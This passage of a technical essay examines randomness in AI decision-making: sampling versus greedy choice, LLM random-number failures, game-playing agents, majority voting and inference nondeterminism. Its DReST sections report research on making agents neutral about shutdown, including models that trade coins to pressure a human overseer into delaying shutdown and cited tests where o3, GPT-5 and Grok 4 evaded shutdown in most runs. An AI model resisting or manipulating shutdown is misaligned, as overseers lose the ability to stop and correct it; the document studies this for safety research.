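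The model still has to randomise when it sees a 1, but its errors there have less effect. If it accepts 63% of the 1s instead of 43%, 1s make up 39% of the accepted flips instead of 30%, so a 20-point error in the acceptance rate produces only a 9-point error in the share of 1s. With a target of 50%, the model should accept every flip, and all the randomness comes from the software. Anyone who only wants to break a tie evenly could therefore use the software alone.

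### Correct frequencies and independent draws

A sequence can have the right frequencies and still be predictable. Half the values in 0, 1, 0, 1 are ones, but the alternating pattern makes the next value easy to guess. Conversely, if a model asked to flip a fair coin answers "heads" with 80% probability in each new conversation, its answers are independent of one another but biased towards heads.

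*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on a range of distributions, asking for all the values in one answer or for each value in a separate request. With one answer, the median model's frequencies passed a statistical test for 7% of the distributions, and the best model's passed for 40%. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Even for the uniform distribution, the simplest one, the distance from the target was about 0.01 with one answer and about 0.15 with separate requests.

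A likely reason is that a model writing a list has its earlier values in context and can correct the balance, which makes the draws depend on one another. Twenty fair flips contain exactly ten heads only 18% of the time, so a model that produces ten heads in every list of twenty isn't behaving like a fair coin. Such a list would still get a perfect score on tests that compare only the counts with the target.

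*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found this problem when models were asked for 1,024 values in one answer. For uniform distributions, the frequencies were sometimes reasonably accurate, but the values followed an easily exploited pattern. Across repeated runs, the first and second values didn't follow the target distribution. For a bell curve, the first value always fell within a very small range.

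Most tie-breaking depends on the first value a model generates. A system that opens a new conversation for each user and makes one random choice in it uses only first draws, and a well-balanced list of a thousand values is little evidence that those first draws are balanced.

Training to follow instructions may be part of the cause. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that, in experiments with biased dice, models without this training generally did better than their instruction-trained counterparts.

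### Training a model to prescribed odds

Buchanan and Foster set the odds by changing the network itself. They took Llama 3.1 (8B), the model with the smallest κ in their portfolio experiment, and fine-tuned two copies of it to have particular attitudes to risk. One copy was to be almost indifferent to risk, with a risk aversion ρ* of 0.0001, and the other was to be more cautious, with 0.0045. For each training menu they computed the logit gap that the model ought to have,

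$$\Delta z^* = \kappa\,\big(\Delta\mu - \rho^*\,\Delta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\big),$$

and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between this target and the model's actual gap. The method needs no sampled answers and no reward. If two portfolios tie under the target preferences, the target gap is zero, and training pushes back against any departure from an even split.

They then estimated κ and ρ again on menus that the models had not seen in training.

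| | Before fine-tuning | Target ρ* = 0.0001 | Target ρ* = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ρ | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Estimated κ | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Favoured label's share, identical options | 58% | 50.3% | 50.7% |

These estimates imply that, given a choice between a safe portfolio (10% return, 20% standard deviation) and a risky one (15% return, 45% standard deviation), the original model picks the risky one about 40% of the time, the first copy 99% and the second 11%.

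Going by the standard errors Buchanan and Foster report, the estimates miss their targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors, so both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper says they lie within them. The misses hardly matter in practice, since on a menu with the risks above they would move an otherwise even choice by about 0.6 and 2 percentage points.

So training can set both a model's preferences and its choice noise, at least for one kind of decision. Training also nearly removed the preference for one label over the other when the options were identical. It didn't reliably reduce the effect of adding an inferior third portfolio, which changed the odds between the original two by a factor of about 1.2 before training, 1.1 in the first copy and 1.5 in the second. The test menus were new but described the same kind of portfolio, so it's unclear whether the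 cautious copy would be cautious in other kinds of decision.

### The DReST reward

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to encourage random choice, but this needs an unusual reward, since ordinary rewards tend to concentrate a policy on one of several good options. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed such a reward because an advanced agent might resist shutdown if it can achieve more by staying on. They propose training agents to have preferences between courses of action with the same time until shutdown, but no preference between courses with different times. The agent should pick a time until shutdown at random and then do as well as possible within it.

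Their reward is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same small task many times in a row. On run number $i$ of the series, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could have collected at this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable, and the first factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

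With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the factor is 1 on the first run. On the second run, it is 0.949 for repeating the first run's length and 1.054 for the other length. After ten short runs in a row, it is 0.59 for another short run and 1.69 for a long one.

An agent that remembered its earlier choices would alternate between short and long without any randomness. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by hiding the history. The agent observes its position, which coins are left and whether a certain button is still there, but not how many runs came before or how they ended, so it has to use the same probabilities every time.

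Two runs are enough to see why an even split is then best. If the agent chooses the long run with probability $p$, both runs have the same length with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is smallest at $p$ = 0.5. An agent that takes the best coin each time earns 2.001 on average with an even split and 1.949 if it always picks the same length. The difference grows with the number of runs, and over 64 runs the agent earns about 67 with an even split and about 19 with a fixed length. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of two or more runs, every optimal policy splits evenly and takes the best option within each length.

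They also considered a simpler way to randomise, estimating the value of each action and applying softmax. They rejected it because softmax would give every poor action a noticeable probability, and they wanted a random choice between lengths but a firm one within each length.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

*Neutrality* measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, using the entropy of its distribution over them. With two lengths, a 50/50 split scores 1 bit, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and a fixed choice scores 0. *Usefulness* is the expected value of the coins the agent collects, as a share of the maximum available at the length it chose.

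The first tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, with an average neutrality of 0.20. Ten DReST agents averaged 0.99, equivalent to a split of about 54/46 between the two run lengths. Usefulness was slightly lower with DReST, at 0.90 compared with 0.94.

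These agents stored a separate set of probabilities for each situation, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to a new board. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks instead and tested them on boards that were not in the training set. A2C, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
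| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

They report usefulness gains of 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C (17% for A2C when calculated from the rounded scores). They suggest that random choice protects the agents from overfitting, as other kinds of noise in training do. Consistent with this, the ordinary PPO agent scored higher than the DReST agent on the training boards (0.947 compared with 0.886). But they tried 48 combinations of settings for DReST with PPO and only 18 for the ordinary reward, so better tuning could explain some of the gain on new boards.

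Cullen and colleagues also gave Llama 3.2 (3B) the task as a multiple-choice question, in which pressing the button gave the agent time to reach a more valuable coin. After training with an ordinary reward, the model chose the best long run in all 1,000 test prompts. After DReST training, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never picked a worse option.

The more important test is whether such a model will give up coins to avoid early shutdown. In one prompt, the default is a 90% chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of late shutdown with 46. The agent can influence a human overseer to change the chances to 25% early and 75% late, but it then gets only 8 coins if shutdown is early or 30 if it is late. This raises the expected total from 23.5 to 24.5, although the agent gets fewer coins than it would by default for either shutdown time.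 A neutral agent should refuse, because it won't give up coins to change how long it runs. The model with ordinary training accepted the trade in 91% of such prompts, and the DReST model accepted it in 47%.

The team later repeated the study with larger models and a wider range of tasks, reading the probabilities directly from the logits.

| | Qwen3 (8B), before and after | Llama 3.1 (8B), before and after |
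|---|---|---|
| Probability of the longer run | 99.5%, 48.7% | 78.9%, 50.2% |
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.23 |
| Prompts where influencing is the likeliest option | 59%, 1% | 53%, 0% |

The training prompts offered only guaranteed outcomes, so the change in behaviour towards gambles is a generalisation, though an incomplete one. The theory predicts that a neutral agent never accepts a costly gamble of this kind, but Qwen sampled at τ = 1 would still accept 30% of the time.

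### Indifference and lack of preference

Thornley, Cullen and their co-authors define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Cullen and colleagues argue that this fits how we describe people. Someone who picks X over Y 70% of the time presumably has no preference, because otherwise they would be deliberately taking the worse option 30% of the time.

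In a random utility model, the same behaviour arises because the person values A more and chooses with some noise. For a language model, the other 30% of choices need not be deliberate, since the sampling software produces them. Taken literally, the definition also implies that no model sampled from the full softmax distribution has any preferences, because softmax gives every option some probability. The researchers avoid this in practice by treating probabilities very close to 1 as certain.

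The bigger difficulty is that an even split has two possible explanations. An *indifferent* agent values both options equally, so any improvement to one should lead the agent to choose it. An agent that *lacks a preference* in the stronger sense has no common scale for comparing the two, so a small improvement to one shouldn't decide its choice. For example, someone torn between two careers usually stays torn if one offers an extra £10 a year.

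The distinction affects safety. If a long run and a short run are worth exactly the same, neither kind of agent will give up anything to change their chances. But if the long run is worth 1.2 and the short run 1, an agent that puts both on one scale gains 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13 by raising the chance of the long run from 10% to 75%, and it will give up anything worth less than that to do so. Real tasks seldom produce exact ties, so an agent stays neutral only if it still has no preference when one option is made somewhat better.

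A choice curve can distinguish indifference from a lack of preference. Adding a bonus of 2τ to one option raises an indifferent softmax chooser's probability of choosing it from 50% to 88% (with values serving as logits). Without a preference, the probability should stay where it was. A very small bonus is a poor test, since 0.2τ moves the softmax chooser only to 55%. The safest design is to choose a bonus large enough to decide between two runs of the *same* length, then add it to one of two runs of different lengths.

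The first gridworld experiments can't include this test because the agent sees whether a coin is present but not its value. Raising a coin's value after training therefore doesn't change what the agent sees. Thornley and colleagues varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1, without dividing by $m$, but they trained new agents for each value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 bits for values from 0.1 to 10. These results are evidence that the reward tolerates some imbalance, though 0.5 bits can mean an 89/11 split. They don't show how a trained agent responds to a bonus.

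The multiple-choice experiment with Llama 3.2 comes much closer. Each prompt has a lower and a higher coin, whose values differ by 1 to 25. When choosing between two long runs, the model never took the lower coin after pressing the button. Its choice between the best long run and the best short run was roughly even, despite the same difference in coin value.

A fixed preference for short runs could produce the even total if the model always chose the short run when the difference was small and the long run when it was large. But neutrality averaged 0.966 across individual prompts, so the model must have been close to even on most of them. No single scale of coin values, with or without a fixed bonus for short runs, fits both results.

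This is good evidence for a lack of preference in the behavioural sense. Its main limitation is that training rewarded this same pattern, in prompts of the same form with smaller numbers. A harder test would use a kind of bonus that never appeared in training, such as a long run that also saves the user money.

The later study includes controls that vary how influencing shutdown affects the score. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score at each length, chose about evenly when it made no difference, and leaned against it when it lowered the score. A softmax chooser that valued the score at each length and ignored the probability of each length would behave in roughly this way, so the result is consistent with neutrality plus ordinary choice noise, which the theory doesn't include. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every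 length, so it seems to have learned a broader aversion.

Thornley and colleagues get from random choice between guaranteed outcomes to good behaviour in gambles by assuming that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't pay to shift probability between them. They compare an agent that breaks this rule to a person who decides to settle something by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. The assumption is plausible for a competent agent, but the 30% and 23% rates show that training on guaranteed outcomes doesn't fully produce this behaviour in these models.

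### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality reduces performance too much, though he doesn't dispute the step from random choice to lack of preference. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins on the board, whereas a neutral agent often ends the run early with less. He points out that designers of such boards can make the loss as large as they like by putting more coins within reach of the longer run.

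The loss can be any number of coins, but it is limited as a share of what the best policy would collect. If the agent splits evenly between two lengths, it gets the better one half the time, so it loses at most half. With ten lengths, it could lose up to nine-tenths. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Judging by the coin values in their Llama 3.2 test, the DReST model collected about 9% less than the model with ordinary training.

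Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they would be better off keeping the money. This person ignores how paying would affect their chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it will run.

Earlier work by Thornley contains a partial answer. Outside a gridworld, almost every action leaves some chance of each run length, so a deployed agent chooses between gambles and has no reason to pick a length at random. According to Cullen and colleagues, it would act like an agent that maximises its expected score while believing that it can't affect when it shuts down. Such an agent avoids the loss from choosing lengths at random, but it still has the drawback that the tax comparison describes, because it won't give anything up for extra running time, even when that time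 would be worth it. Thornley intends this, since an agent that made sacrifices for useful extra time might also make them to prevent its shutdown.

Whether such training is worth its drawbacks then depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the evidence is weak. He cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which three models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) evaded a shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while working through a list of problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

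## Head-to-head comparisons of sampled and greedy versions of one policy

A model trained with DReST is neutral only when it samples its choices, because greedy choice with the same weights would always pick the same length for a given prompt. One network therefore gives two policies, which researchers can compare by changing only the choice rule.

### Video games

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared sampled and greedy action selection in ProcGen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels. For each of eight games, Keshari trained six agents with PPO on 200 levels, then tested them on 100 new levels under both rules. Random play on the same levels gave a baseline. The table shows average scores on the new levels, with standard errors across the six agents.

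| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 ± 0.30 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 ± 0.31 | 3.57 ± 0.62 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 ± 0.21 | 0.45 ± 0.14 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 ± 1.11 | 17.89 ± 1.40 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 ± 0.75 | 3.19 ± 0.89 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 ± 0.49 | 2.28 ± 0.69 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 ± 0.39 | 25.79 ± 0.41 |

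In Miner, all six agents scored above random play when they sampled their actions and below it when they chose greedily. In Heist, which gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, the agents completed about 29% of levels when sampling and 5% when greedy, compared with 32% for random play. In Fruitbot, all six agents scored higher when they chose greedily.

Near ties could explain why greedy choice does worse than random choice. If the action with a slightly higher logit returns the agent to the same state, a greedy agent repeats it indefinitely, as in the undiscounted corridor, while a random agent eventually escapes. Keshari considers this plausible but doesn't isolate the effect. A direct test would be to sample only in states where the top two logits are close and act greedily everywhere else.

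Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions caused the low greedy scores. ProcGen offers 15 actions, but each game has only 4 to 11 distinct ones. If a policy's probability of going left is split among three equivalent actions, greedy choice may go right instead. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions, then chose the group with the highest total. This changed the chosen behaviour on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but scores stayed below random play in both games. Duplicates are therefore probably not the main cause, though the grouping was imperfect because two actions can be equivalent in one state and different in another.

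These agents had little training, and most were far from mastering their games. In *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, Jang, Yang and Choi (2025) trained PPO agents for slightly longer on eight Atari games. They trained five agents per game and tested each agent for 100 episodes under each rule. The average scores were as follows.

| Game | Greedy | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
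| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 8,113 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 | 96 |
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 733 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 407 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 90.8 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 |

The τ = 0.1 column is the most informative about near ties. At that temperature, a logit gap of 0.5 gives odds of 148 to 1, so the sampled agent rarely departs from the greedy choice unless the leading logits are closer than that. Randomising those few choices raised the score by 37% in Kung-Fu Master and 29% in Breakout, lowered it by 3% in Qbert, and made little difference in the other games.

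Jang and colleagues count five games in which some form of sampling beat greedy choice. This count favors sampling because they picked the best of ten alternatives after seeing the results. Sampling's 12-point lead in Enduro is about one standard error, even if all 500 episodes are independent. The gains in Breakout and Kung-Fu Master are far too large to be explained by random variation between episodes, but the tables pool the five agents, so one or two of them could account for the gains.

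The paper also concludes that more randomness generally makes scores less stable, but its tables show the opposite in those two games. In Breakout, the standard deviation was 96% of the average score under greedy choice and 59% at τ = 0.5. A greedy agent would produce this pattern if it got stuck in a bad loop in some episodes but not others.

Their explanation for the losses at high temperatures is also doubtful. After an unlikely action, the outcome was usually worse than the network had forecast, which they interpret as overfitting in the forecasts. But the forecast is an average over the actions the policy normally takes, so a worse-than-average action leads to an outcome below the forecast even when the forecast is perfect.

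### Why a wrong guess repeats itself

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows the looping problem in a simple experiment. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. Each wrong guess loses the agent 1 point and brings back the same picture, and a right guess ends the episode. A greedy value-based agent learned to name the training pictures correctly. On new pictures, it either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. Two modified versions did better, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked down its list of labels in order of confidence.

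For an agent that guesses until it is correct but cannot remember its failed guesses, the best policy is random. If the agent guesses the correct label $y$ with probability $\pi_y$ on each attempt, it needs $1/\pi_y$ attempts on average. If it assigns probability $p_y$ to each label $y$ being correct, the expected number of attempts is $\sum_y p_y/\pi_y$, which is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. With two labels at 55% and 45%, the agent should guess them 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and it makes about one mistake on average. At 90% and 10%, it should guess them 75% and 25% of the time. An agent that remembers its failed guesses averages fewer mistakes, 0.45 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

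This supports randomising when an agent is unsure and can try again. It doesn't support using the same amount of randomness everywhere, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is about its current situation. Ghosh and colleagues prove that generic methods such as an entropy bonus can do arbitrarily badly on new tasks.

### Robot control

In simulated robot control, greedy choice usually does at least as well as sampling. The policy is typically a bell curve over joint forces, and its greedy version applies the average force. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that the average action generally earned higher reward than sampled actions on a four-legged walking task. *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) finds that PPO did no worse on similar tasks when evaluated deterministically. A bell curve has only one peak, so these agents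 aren't choosing between two separate options that are nearly tied, and sampling mostly makes their movements less precise. Removing the noise can still reduce performance. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) constructs a task in which the loss is at least proportional to the size of the noise used in training.

### Policy churn

Freezing the weights makes a greedy policy look more stable than it is during training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changed in two value-based agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. A single training update changed it in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. Over the 10 million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state would change about a million times. The researchers also asked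 more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

Much of this churn doesn't improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, the rate was still about 5% per update.

Small value gaps make churn more likely. In a simplified case with two actions, suppose an update shifts the gap between their estimated values by a random amount with standard deviation $s$, and the gaps across states are spread evenly from 0 to $G$. The favourite then changes in about $0.4s/G$ of states. Churn reaches 10% when $s$ is about a quarter of $G$, and doubling every gap halves the churn.

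Schaul and colleagues found the same relationship when they used Advantage Learning, which lowers the estimated values of inferior actions and so widens the gaps. Churn fell substantially. It also fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model, so small gaps alone are not enough to cause churn. They attribute churn to noisy updates in a network where learning about one state alters the values of all the others.

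Most of the changes in the greedy action were also not between duplicate actions, such as two buttons with the same effect throughout a game. They could still be between actions that are nearly equal in one particular state, for example moving left while falling, or moving up before left instead of after it. If there are many such states, that would explain how the greedy action can keep changing while the score doesn't.

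Churn also helps the agent explore. Without epsilon-greedy's random actions, agents still learned well in many games, because frequent changes in their preferred action led them to try different ones. When these agents acted on an older copy of their network, which slowed the changes, performance often collapsed.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, uses both rules within a single game. Before each move, it explores possible continuations and counts how often the search tried each move. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives the formula for turning these counts into probabilities,

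$$\pi_a \propto N_a^{1/\tau},$$

where $N_a$ is the visit count of move $a$. This is softmax with the logarithm of the count as the logit. If two moves receive 420 and 380 of 800 visits, the leader has a probability of 52.5% at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 0.1.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes training games in which the program sampled the first 30 *plies* (single moves by one side) and then always played the most visited move. The program also added random noise to the network's initial move probabilities. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the network needs varied games to learn to evaluate many kinds of position, but that sampling also makes the games weaker. Sampling only in the opening limits this harm. If each sampled move has a 2% chance of being a serious mistake, a player who samples ten moves has an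 18% chance of making at least one, and a player who samples forty has a 55% chance. However, sampling only in the opening also makes later positions less varied.

*Search-contempt* compared play at two temperatures, with 100 games at each. Games at the lower temperature were high quality and mostly ended in draws, while play at the higher one was weaker and produced about as many decisive games as draws. The paper doesn't state the temperatures, so the result shows only the direction of the effect of temperature.

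Fully trained versions of AlphaZero also need deliberate randomness to play different games. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the program as approximately deterministic for a fixed amount of search. To compare chess variants, the researchers generated 10,000 fast games per variant. They sampled moves for the first 20 plies in proportion to a softmax of the visit counts, then played the top move for the rest of the game.

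In matches, variation between games can come from the opponent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) prints ten games from AlphaZero's 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish. Two of them are identical for six moves by each side, and then Stockfish plays a different move.

### Language models across temperatures

Language models often perform about equally well on average with greedy choice and with moderate sampling. *EVALOOOP* (2025) tested 13 models on a programming benchmark that alternates between writing code and summarising it, and counted how many rounds each model could sustain. Over five runs, the average was 6.38 rounds with greedy choice and 6.37 with sampling.

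Smaller models can be more sensitive to temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026) asked three of Google's Gemini 3 models to write programs that build 3D objects, at five temperatures and with three seeds each. For Pro, the largest, 69.2% of programs ran at temperature 0 (greedy choice), 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1.0, and quality dropped only at 2.0. Flash was similarly robust. Flash Lite, the smallest, did best at 0.7 and got worse above 1.0. With greedy choice, it also wrote about 63,000 tokens of reasoning per task, far more than with sampling. Repetitive loops in the reasoning could be the cause, but the paper's token counts don't establish that.

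*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) found a clearer advantage for greedy choice in a model that can fill in the words of a text in any order. It compared four rules for deciding which position to fill next, using 1,000 prompts, and scored each text by its *perplexity*, which is high when another language model assigns the words low probability. Greedy choice gave the lowest perplexity. The difference between the best and worst ordering rules was 4.2 under greedy choice, 20.9 at τ = 0.7, and 495 at τ = 1. But predictable text has lower perplexity, so this measure favours greedy choice, and it doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

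Sampled and greedy versions of a policy can have the same average score but behave differently on near ties. Suppose a model is almost evenly split between a right and a wrong answer on 20 of a benchmark's 200 tasks. It gives the right answer a probability of 55% on ten of them and 45% on the other ten. Sampling gets ten of the 20 right on average. Greedy decoding, which always picks the more probable answer, also gets ten right, but they are the same ten every time. A user with one of the other ten tasks always gets a wrong answer from greedy decoding but has a 45% chance of a right one from sampling.

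Averages can also make greedy results look too precise. If a small change in wording can make each of those 20 tasks succeed or fail, the greedy score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 tasks, or 1.1 percentage points, across equally reasonable prompts. Repeating the same greedy run won't reveal this variation. Averaging five sampled runs would cut the noise from the random draws to about 0.5 points.

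Outsiders can't run this comparison on many recent models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 of 205 models as offering no control over temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. A few of the 33 accept a temperature setting but ignore it.

### The tokens where continuations diverge

Comparing individual tokens avoids the problem with averages. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of more than a million token choices at τ = 1. Entropy was below 0.01 natural units at over half the positions. If only two tokens were possible, the likelier one would have a probability of about 99.9% or more. At the top 20% of positions, entropy was above 0.672, which corresponds to a split of 60/40 or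 closer between two tokens. The paper calls the tokens at these high-entropy positions *forking tokens*. Many are words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose".

They then set separate temperatures for the forking tokens and for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it at the forks gave much better results. So the effect of temperature on this task depends mainly on a minority of positions. Reinforcement learning also leaves most of those positions in place, with about 87% of the highest-entropy positions unchanged after 1,360 training steps on a larger Qwen model.

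However, high entropy at a token means that the logits are nearly tied, and the choice may not affect the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution, and that most reflected variation in phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which has high entropy but almost no effect on meaning.

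*Reasoning Pattern Matters* tests high-entropy positions as candidate forks by substituting one of the other likely tokens and letting the model continue from there. Comparing how often the continuations succeed gives an estimate of the value gap between the tokens, separate from the logit gap. This takes many continuations when the value gap is also small. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes nearly 400 continuations from each token.

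### Majority voting

A user who wants the model's most probable answer can sample many complete solutions and take the most common final answer. Greedy choice doesn't reliably find that answer, because it works one token at a time. In the earlier example, the model approves the request in 60% of samples. Greedy choice always refuses it, while a majority vote over 101 samples approves it about 98% of the time.

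Voting works less well as the answers get closer. Let $d$ be the difference between the probabilities of two possible answers. The number of votes needed for the more probable one to win with a given reliability is about

$$n \approx z^2\,\frac{1-d^2}{d^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% reliability. Near a tie, halving the difference quadruples the number of votes.

| Split between two answers | Leader wins with 101 votes | Votes needed for 95% |
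|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 98% | 65 |
| 55/45 | 84% | about 270 |
| 52/48 | 66% | about 1,700 |
| 51/49 | 58% | about 6,800 |

Voting is therefore a compromise between sampling and greedy choice. Close to a tie, the outcome of 101 votes at temperature τ is about as sensitive to a change in logits as a single draw at τ/8. Voting makes the system more consistent, but a small disturbance to its probabilities changes the result more often.

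The most common answer can also be wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 45% and a single wrong answer has 55%, one sample is right 45% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 samples is right only 16% of the time. Voting helps most when errors are spread across many different answers. A correct answer with a probability of 30% almost always wins a vote over 101 samples against ten different wrong answers at 7% each.

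Voting also doesn't remove a position premium, because every sample from the same prompt shares it. Ministral preferred one label 96% of the time when the portfolios were identical, so a majority vote of 101 samples would choose that label almost every time. Splitting the votes equally between the two orders of the options helps, but a large premium still multiplies the number of answers needed to detect a weak preference, as it does in forced-choice experiments.

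## Observation of running systems: near ties at temperature zero

With greedy choice, the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but on real servers it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large open-weight Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

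### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they may round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes each logit from a long sum of products, after many layers of similar sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the logits slightly.

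Many servers use *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.05 and 19.95 therefore both round to 20.0, and a gap of 0.1 becomes an exact tie. The tie-breaking rule then determines which token is chosen, and it may be the one whose logit was lower before rounding.

Rounding can also magnify a difference. If a change in the order of addition raises the first logit from 20.05 to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125 instead of 20.0, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.125. *Float16*, another 16-bit format, covers a smaller range of numbers more finely. Its values are about 0.016 apart between 16 and 32, which is close enough to keep 20.05 and 19.95 distinct. In the 32-bit format *float32*, values in that range are about 0.000002 apart.

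### How other users' requests change the result

The software that runs a language model normally fixes the order of addition for a given workload. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. They reject the common explanation that a language model's output varies because a graphics processor has many cores working at once and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first.

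The software adds numbers in different orders for different workloads. A server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*. In a large batch, each core can calculate complete sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the subtotals. A user's logits can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The same set of simultaneous requests would always give the same answers, but an individual user can't see or control the other requests.

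The remedy is *batch-invariant* software, which divides each sum in the same way whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software is slower, however. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, the open-source inference engine vLLM produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with its default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a version that had a better attention component. The researchers had not yet put much effort into optimising the batch-invariant versions.

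*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that deterministic settings reduce throughput by roughly 33%. It also reports that hosted services do not currently guarantee determinism, and quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs at temperature 0. Batching and rounding cause this variation together, because batching changes the order of addition and the order affects the result only because of rounding. *GYROval* attributes the variation to batching and not to rounding.

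### How far token probabilities move

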